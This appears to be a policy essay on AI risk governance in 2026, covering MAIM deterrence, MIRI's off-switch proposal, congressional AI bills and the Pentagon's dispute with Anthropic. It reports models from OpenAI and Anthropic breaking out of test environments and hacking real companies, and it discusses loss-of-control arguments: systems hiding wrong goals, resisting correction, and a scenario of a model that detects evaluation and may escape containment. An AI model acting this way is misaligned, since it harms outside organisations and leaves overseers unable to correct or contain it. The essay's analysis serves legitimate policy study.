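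Under mutual assured destruction, each side can strike back after being attacked. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the effect in a formula for the smallest prize that would tempt a country to strike first:

V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the initial cost. Suppose, for illustration, that D is 1,000 and I is 10. The prize must then be worth 1,020 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of success, and 9,100 to justify one with a 10% chance. Missiles hidden in submarines keep that chance low, so waiting makes sense.

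The paper finds no such protection in a race for general AI. If the leader succeeds, its rival can no longer strike back, and if the leader loses control of the AI, the rival suffers too, so waiting is dangerous. This gives good reason to doubt that rivals will be as patient as nuclear powers, but it doesn't refute MAIM, which relies on stopping the project before either outcome.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that AI clearly fails four and may fail the other three.

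| Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotaging AI |
|---|---|
| A launch is a clear line | Progress is gradual |
| Radar and satellites detect missiles | Developers may hide their work |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attackers can disguise themselves |
| Some weapons survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail |
| Weapons do not launch themselves | AI may escape control |
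| Both sides understand the rules | Few officials think in these terms |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison unfair because MAIM depends on acting first, not on retaliation. They compare it instead to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. If they are right, the conditions about identifying the attacker and surviving a first strike matter much less, but the other five still apply. The Iranian comparison is also imperfect because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. In the early 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme but decided against it, even though China had no bomb yet.

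*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The comparison holds best for the strategic problem, because both technologies have civilian and military uses, could cause harm on a global scale, and make rivals fear what the other will do with a lead. Both also depend on physical materials that few suppliers can produce. Advanced chips are somewhat like uranium in this respect, though they are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive.

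The comparison is much weaker for the technology itself. Software is far easier to copy than warheads, as Danzig pointed out in 2018. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments ran the first nuclear programmes. Most uses of AI are civilian, so an attack on a data centre could also disrupt banks, hospitals and other businesses, and the country attacked might see it as an attack on its whole economy. No event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments that they face the same danger.

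Hatz argues that an imperfect comparison can still be useful, partly because governments can learn from it what not to copy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Supporters of MAIM can take some encouragement from this, since they also expect shared vulnerability to lead to agreement. But the nuclear agreement came after two decades of crises, including the Cuban missile crisis, which nearly ended in war.

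### Protection instead of threats

RAND analysts proposed alternatives in 2026. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with no single moment when one country wins everything. The United States and China could therefore promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep up with the other's progress, improve its intelligence gathering, and protect its data centres by dispersing, hiding and strengthening them. Mazarr calls this "Resilient Equilibrium". *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry.

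Hendrycks and RAND give opposite advice about data centres, and both appeal to the Cold War, when the superpowers protected their missiles but agreed in a 1972 treaty to leave most of their cities undefended. RAND treats a data centre like a missile silo, where everyone is safer if an enemy cannot destroy it. Hendrycks treats it more like a missile defence, which alarms the enemy because it lets its owner attack without fear of retaliation. RAND's advice is better if superintelligence would bring only a gradual advantage. If it would bring sudden dominance, a protected data centre would be very threatening, and a promise not to attack it would be hard to keep.

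Others would use similar threats to enforce a treaty. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), allows narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium.

Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which wide use of AI mattered as much as having the best model. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organisation, has urged policymakers to carry out the whole strategy. The United States was already pursuing much of the strategy's nonproliferation and competitiveness agenda through chip controls and support for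 American industry. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 would provide some of the communication MAIM requires, but they presented it as cooperation on safety.

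## How did loss of human control become a matter for Congress?

Loss of human control became a pressing matter for Congress in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another company. Two days later a Democrat and a Republican introduced a House bill that would let officials order such a system shut down. Researchers had warned of the danger for years, and a few security analysts had begun to plan for it, but most officials had ranked it well behind misuse and competition with China. By early December 2026 lawmakers had proposed several remedies but passed none.

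### How an AI system could escape correction

Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their goals, so they can't be sure what a system has learned to pursue. That matters little while the system is weak, because people can see when it goes wrong and retrain it. It becomes dangerous when the system is better than its overseers at planning, hacking and persuasion, and they can no longer reliably judge its work. A system with the wrong goal also has a reason to hide it, since people who noticed would change the goal or switch the system off. Even a system with no hostility to people has reason to keep running and gain more money and computing power, because these make almost any goal easier to reach.

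An intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their own successors, could make all this happen quickly, because each generation might arrive before anyone understood the previous one.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) lists five assumptions behind the argument about loss of control. AI progress may speed up once AI does the research. Useful abilities, such as strategic planning, may be impossible to develop without dangerous ones. Systems may become agents that act on goals, developers may fail to control those goals, and methods of control may fall behind. Wasil and colleagues think the government should prepare if even some of these assumptions are true. That is reasonable advice for planners, but a full loss of control requires several of the assumptions to be true together. Developers can manage a system with badly chosen goals if their means of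 control keep up, and rapid progress is much less frightening if they can set the goals.

### MIRI's case for an off switch

In May 2025 a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the argument to the US national security community in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. MIRI began with technical research and turned towards policy only in 2023. The paper calls loss of control, probably ending in human extinction, "the default outcome" if anyone builds superintelligence soon. It also warns of misuse, war between great powers, and "lock-in", in which something like a global dictatorship becomes permanent.

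The team described four ways the world might respond:

- Governments build an "off switch" for dangerous AI development and later use it to halt work on frontier models.
- The US government runs a national project, racing to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. Aschenbrenner and Amodei had sketched versions of this.
- Washington keeps a light touch and leaves companies mostly alone.
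- Countries hold one another back by threatening sabotage, as in MAIM.

It then rated the danger in each case:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The team used "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. Tracking advanced chips would be a large part of it. A halt would be the decision to use the switch, and it would last until researchers could justify resuming the work, possibly for decades.

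Keeping the two apart lets MIRI appeal to people who reject its forecast. An official who finds extinction far-fetched may still want governments to be able to stop AI development in an emergency, and the same monitoring would help against terrorists. This is the most persuasive part of the proposal. The ratings are less persuasive, because they come from people who already favoured a halt, and the low scores for a halt are justified only if countries agree to it and comply. The team listed the difficulty of achieving this among the drawbacks. It also gave the halt a medium risk of lock-in, perhaps because any authority strong enough to stop AI development worldwide would be hard to remove.

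### Planning for an emergency

MIRI's team listed some 400 questions for researchers to answer, including one about an emergency response plan. Wasil and colleagues had already started work on that question. They wrote three scenarios, using a method from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats whose nature and timing they can't predict. In one scenario, an AI system escapes control. In another, a foreign actor steals a powerful model. In the third, users get around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each scenario, they examined how the federal government would find out and what it could do.

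The loss-of-control scenario takes place inside an AI company whose new model speeds up research about tenfold. Testing shows that the model can recognise when it is being evaluated, and staff fear it may soon be able to hack its way out of the secure research space. The model behaves helpfully, but the evaluators don't believe they could tell if it were lying. The company uses the model anyway because it fears that a less careful rival will overtake it. A few worried employees might alert the government, but they don't know whom to contact, and the officials who might listen are concentrating on China and misuse.

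To address gaps like these, Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline staffed by people who could recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with companies' employees, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. They also recommended response plans with triggers agreed in advance, and drills to test those plans. A scenario can show that nobody is responsible for responding to an event, which is worth knowing even if events take another course. Wasil and colleagues did not claim that a scenario could show the event was likely, which it cannot do.

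A year later, *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, by Chorev and Predd of RAND (2025), made a broader case for planning. It noted that the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had each upset a president's strategy. Officials could see the trends behind these events but mostly failed to plan for their worst forms. Chorev and Predd expected AI to be even more disruptive, and wanted leaders to be ready whether or not they had high expectations of the technology.

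An official who accepts this reasoning can take loss of control seriously without thinking it likely. But the same reasoning applies to any disaster someone can describe, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on this one.

### Tests that reached real companies

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. They were a version of GPT and an unreleased model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and during the test they broke out of the test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. The company called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised stronger protections for future tests.

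Anthropic began checking its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the live systems of three organisations. The incidents dated back to April. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model reached a working database, another's malicious software ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets.

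The damage fell far short of any definition of catastrophe. The way the incidents came to light is more worrying. Hugging Face publicly disclosed what had happened before OpenAI did. Anthropic found its own cases about three months after the earliest one, and only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look.

### Faulty tests or dangerous systems?

The way the tests were set up can explain these incidents without any hostile intent by the models. The testers had given the models hacking tasks. In Anthropic's case, they had also told the models that the environment was sealed, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. A model that attacks what it takes for a practice target is following instructions, and the fault lies with the people who set up the exercise. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) reports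 that Anthropic called the episode a failure of containment. If this explanation is complete, the remedy is to build better tests, and Congress has no need to legislate about rogue AI.

Three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, is a poor measure of how cautious the models are. The rate may be low because most of the runs offered no route to the outside world.

People who fear loss of control reply that their argument requires only that a capable system pursue its task in ways its developer neither intended nor noticed, not that the system be hostile. They can also point out that OpenAI's models broke through their isolation themselves, whereas Anthropic's environment was open by mistake. Anthropic drew this contrast in its own defence, but it conceded that Claude's actions "fall short of ideal behavior", which suggests that it did not blame the set-up for everything.

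The reply is right about containment and monitoring, which both failed at leading companies during tests of abilities that everyone involved knew were dangerous. These failures support the assumption that methods of control are falling behind. The incidents are much weaker evidence that AI systems have dangerous goals of their own, because the models were overdoing a task that people had given them. Anthropic's cases also don't show whether the models would have resisted correction, because nobody noticed in time to try correcting them. It would be far stronger evidence if a model broke into an outside system when nobody had asked it to hack, or hid what it had done.

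### Coxon's warning

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X. He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and said that the people developing AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. The post passed 150 million views, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*.

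Colleagues and rivals backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed that staff hold this belief, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at CAISI, said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk.

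Some critics of AI companies suspect that such warnings are a form of advertising, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public. Coxon answered that he had left two months before his equity would have vested and no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger and Marks still work for the company, so his answer does not apply to them.

Coxon's post makes two claims, and one is better supported than the other. His colleagues are excellent sources on what people at AI companies believe, but they know less about whether the belief is true. Although they have seen unreleased models, a figure such as 10 per cent is a personal judgment, and people who already fear AI are probably more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

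The warning drew immediate responses in Washington. A senior Pentagon official dismissed it, but Senator Josh Hawley demanded details of the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI, and Representative Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress on AI, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). On 14 September, AI-related stocks fell around the world after the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace.

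### The kill switch bill

On 23 July 2026, Representative Ted Lieu, who in 2024 had wanted to know exactly what harm an AI law would prevent, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

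One ground for such an order is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Fines would be up to $2 million a day for a company without a working switch and up to $20 million a day for one that defied a shutdown order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

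The definition sensibly avoids the dispute over hostile machines, because officials would have to establish only that a model did something risky and unintended, not why it did so. But an off switch would not have helped Anthropic in April, when nobody knew there was anything to switch off. It also would not affect copies of a model on computers that the developer does not control.

### The Senate draft

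Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on a broader bill. Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee, Thune is the Republican majority leader, and Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the talks. Their draft would give developers of the most capable models a "duty of care", meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The Secretary of Commerce could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test products, according to Rozen (2026) in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*.

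Under the draft, officials could also block the release of a model they judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would bar states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which suggests misuse concerned him at least as much as loss of control.

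These terms come from aides and lobbyists, because the senators had published no text. The extent of the government's power was still under discussion, and nobody had explained what would count as "reasonable". That definition matters a great deal when experts disagree about which precautions work. A court can compare a bridge with accepted engineering standards, but few such standards exist for controlling a frontier model.

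On 10 September the senators seemed close to introducing a bill, perhaps within a week, according to Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz ruled out committee action before the November election and said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" weeks before the new Congress, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Trump had made the effort look less worthwhile by saying existing law already gave the government adequate tools.

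### A ban on superintelligence

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most drastic bill. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

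After the pause, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. This list may be the most consequential part of the bill. Applying it doesn't require deciding whether a machine is superintelligent. But a chatbot that can write a convincing lie has some capacity to deceive, so a strict reading could outlaw products already on sale. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

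Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that had praised the kill switch bill, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

Sanders and Casar have come closer than anyone else in Congress to proposing the halt that MIRI's team wanted, but in a different order. MIRI wanted an international system for monitoring and enforcement before an internationally coordinated halt. The bill would stop American companies first and have the new department work with the State Department on agreements with other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.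 Amodei has said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, which he thinks unlikely. Sanders answered such doubts by citing Ronald Reagan's arms treaty with the Soviet Union. An AI treaty would have to prevent something nobody has built yet, while Reagan's limited weapons that both sides already had and could count.

### Anthropic's own proposal

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill sets its threshold for catastrophe at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026). A large but ordinary cyberattack could meet that threshold. It is far lower than the one Congress set in 2022, when it defined a global catastrophic risk as a threat to civilisation.

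Anthropic's draft bill sets a much higher threshold for government action than the Senate draft. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophic risk was imminent, and outside model evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The Senate draft would let officials act and leave the company to go to court. Safety advocates called Anthropic's version weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that it would override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

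An imminence test protects companies from arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic had reason to want that protection after the government's unexplained order in June. The test works best for a danger that officials can demonstrate, such as a model that reliably gives usable instructions for a weapon. It works poorly for loss of control, because the warning signs may be ambiguous and the developer may be the only one to see them.

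### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | When officials could act | Main powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a risky, unintended action by a model, or in certain other emergencies | Order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in July; still in committee |
| Cruz-Thune-Klobuchar draft | When they judge an advanced model unsafe | Audit companies; block a release | Talks stalled in September without an agreed bill |
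| Sanders-Casar ban | Before development and before release | Ban superintelligence; approve other advanced systems | Unveiled in September; not passed |
| Anthropic's draft | After proving imminent catastrophic risk in court | Block a model | Leaked in October; company promised changes |

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by the time the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has already published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, as Law360 reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Moran is starting a House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. Senator Elissa Slotkin wants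 a joint committee modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

Trump could still veto a bill after the change of control in Congress. He suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI, and two weeks later he chose a voluntary accord with the companies. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, and therefore a good many Republican votes.

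## Why do Pentagon leaders reject the extinction warnings?

Pentagon leaders reject the extinction warnings mainly because they think slow adoption of AI endangers American soldiers more than AI that sometimes misbehaves. They also object to companies limiting what the armed forces may do with their products. This second objection is their strongest, because elected governments should decide how a country fights. They have mostly dismissed the risk of extinction without answering the argument for it, which is the weakest part of their case.

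### What Emil Michael said

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive, spoke at a defence industry conference in Washington on 10 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's warning. He said people easily get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) quotes him as blaming "fear of data centers, fear of change", and other fears that had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". He said the free market, industry-wide cooperation and contact with government could reduce the potential harms.

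Michael takes misuse seriously. In June he called the weaponisation of AI models concerning and said companies must protect them from exploitation (Stassis, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, 2026). But in September he dismissed the fear of AI systems that nobody can stop.

Michael may be right that fear of change helped Coxon's post spread. But frightened people can still be correct, and his explanation doesn't address the argument that a capable system might pursue the wrong goal and resist correction. He also had a stake in the matter, because he had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic, Coxon's former employer, and the two sides were still in court.

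### Speed as protection for soldiers

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth explained this attitude in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Hegseth therefore accepted that the systems would have faults, but judged moving too slowly to be the greater danger.

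A serious argument for this judgment is that an army that waits for flawless software sends soldiers to fight with worse tools, and some of them die as a result. Those deaths are harder to trace to a decision than deaths from a malfunction, so a cautious official rarely gets the blame for them. Rivals won't wait for flawless software. An army also learns things from using a system that it can't learn from laboratory tests, and Hegseth wants feedback from the field "within days not years".

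His orders follow from this. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the Pentagon within 30 days of public release. About three million military and civilian staff are to have access to leading models. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Michael's office runs a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible barriers. He said in a speech that officials would now treat such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

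The ranking makes sense for many ordinary tasks. If a program that drafts supply orders makes mistakes, staff can notice and correct them, and going a year without the program would also do harm. The ranking makes less sense for rare failures with very large consequences. Soldiers cannot learn about those by trial and error, and a fault that takes two months to find will not be found before a 30-day deadline. Hegseth used the phrase "imperfect alignment" for both kinds of failure and gave no estimate of either. Military accidents with AI are a separate risk from extinction, but the same haste could increase both risks.

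### Who may set the limits

The dispute with Anthropic turned these attitudes into a fight over authority. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

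In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's strategy later made similar wording standard for all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, explains that Amodei refused the phrase "all lawful uses" because US law permits domestic surveillance. For example, agencies can buy location records from commercial brokers, and an AI system could combine them into a profile of almost anyone.

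The Pentagon's best reply is that an officer who comes under attack during an operation could hardly wait for a company's approval. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. The head of a software company also can't be voted out, unlike a president who misuses a weapon.

Michael also said that an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation made him doubt that the software would keep working. Press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

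On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would have a veto. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the same day that military contractors could do no business with it.

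### One company, two laws

Hegseth's formal decision on 3 March relied on two laws that let him exclude risky suppliers. The two laws are worded differently, and different courts review decisions made under each.

| | Law of 2010 (section 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Also "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
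| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling in 2026 | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. She found no evidence that Anthropic could disable or alter a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing "I think we are very close here". Lin found the email hard to reconcile with Michael's description of the company as an unacceptable threat.

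She also thought Hegseth was inconsistent in threatening to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. This criticism is less convincing, because an army can depend so heavily on a product that it cannot tolerate the supplier's restrictions, and both threats follow from that dependence.

The appeals court in Washington applied the broader law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot alter a model once it is installed, but it shapes every new version through training, and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and subversion, and that an openly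 stated contract term was neither.

The majority's point about new versions is a good one, but it applies to every AI supplier. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. People who fear loss of control say much the same. If unpredictability justifies excluding Claude, it is also a reason to test Claude's replacements carefully, which is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's haste.

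The two rulings can stand together, because the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Michael said in September that it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers and would finish by the end of the month.

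### Allies outside the department

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, has given fuller reasons than Michael for doubting the extinction warnings. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "doomer" predictions had failed. He argued that they assumed one model would rapidly improve itself and leave the rest behind, but leading companies' models had stayed close in ability. That October he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups.

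His first argument is a fair objection to forecasts in which one company suddenly dominates, but it is less reassuring about dangers that several companies' models share. Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, so competition between the two had not prevented the problem. A slow year is also little guide to what will happen once AI does most AI research. The accusation against Anthropic is about the company's motives and, even if true, would not refute the warnings.

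Sacks seems to object more to delay than to testing. The Brennan Center notes that he dropped his opposition to Trump's June order on early access once the review period was shorter.

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate in which one team argued on military grounds that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk, so adopting an imperfect strategy now is better than waiting for a perfect one. The opposing team agreed that speed matters but feared that looser safeguards would lead to escalation.

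### What markets could handle

Markets deal best with harms that customers notice and can punish by buying elsewhere. If a chatbot gives mechanics bad advice on truck repairs, units will complain and the Pentagon can change suppliers. Hegseth's strategy makes this easier by requiring systems with interchangeable parts. Markets could also ease some of the other fears Michael mentioned. Disputes over data centres are partly about who pays for electricity, which contracts can settle. New businesses may hire people who lose their jobs to AI, though perhaps not soon enough or at the same pay.

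Markets do much worse when the harm falls on outsiders and is larger than the seller could pay for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would earn a company $20 billion but carry a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The company is worth $500 billion, which is the most it can lose.

Expected harm to everyone = 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

Expected loss to the company = 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

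The company gains by releasing the model, even though the expected harm is five times its earnings. An engineered pandemic would fit this pattern. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would be left to sue or to choose another supplier. Hacking is an intermediate case, because customers reward secure products, but the victim of an attack is often not a customer of the company whose AI the attacker used.

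Industry cooperation can fill part of the gap. Anthropic found its models' break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed break-ins by its own models. But the discovery came after the harm, and it depended on companies being willing to admit failures.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic may discourage AI companies from being candid about their models' limits. A buyer needs a manufacturer to explain what a product cannot safely do, and Amodei had done so. He had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, the ordinary market solution. Hegseth instead tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Henderson warned that any replacement would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same designation. A company in that position has less reason to volunteer bad news about its model.

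### Disagreement within the government

Other departments have been more cautious about what AI companies release. In June the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from offering its two strongest models because of a way around their safeguards. Within the previous four months, the Pentagon had punished the company for restricting its product too much. These positions are compatible, since the Pentagon was concerned with the military's own use and Commerce with foreign users. Still, Commerce held back a leading American product because of a danger that nobody had yet seen cause serious harm. Even the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, tests models for hacking ability.

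The White House Accord came less than three weeks after Michael's speech. It relies on company promises and contact with government, much as he had recommended, but it also treats unintended hacking by models, a form of lost control, as a real problem.

Trump's June memorandum on AI in the security agencies combines the two attitudes. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that it tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use. It also forbids suppliers to disable or alter a system in service without the government's approval. Yet it requires systems to be controllable and agencies to be able to cut them off when they go wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act in Congress would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The memorandum and the bill could coexist if the government alone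 could order a shutdown, but engineers would have to build a switch that is secure against enemies and that no supplier could use on its own.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, thinks Congress should set the limits on AI in national security, starting with domestic surveillance. This would address the Pentagon's objection to companies setting the rules, without letting the executive branch decide for itself what "lawful" means. Michael Horowitz, who worked at the Pentagon after writing about AI and military power, asks how the country benefits from losing the technology and talent of a leading AI company.

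Some retired officers also opposed Hegseth's decision. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief for Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and another joined by Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary. Only one outside brief, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, is marked as supporting the Pentagon. The former officials objected to Hegseth's treatment of a supplier, and they could think he misused the law while still finding extinction far-fetched. Serving officers rarely contradict a defence secretary in public, so their silence is poor evidence that they agree with him.

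## Do extinction warnings draw attention away from nearer dangers?

Extinction warnings don't seem to make the public less worried about nearer dangers, according to the best experiments. The warnings' effect on officials is less clear, because officials have limited time and money, and a new worry can draw both away from an older one.

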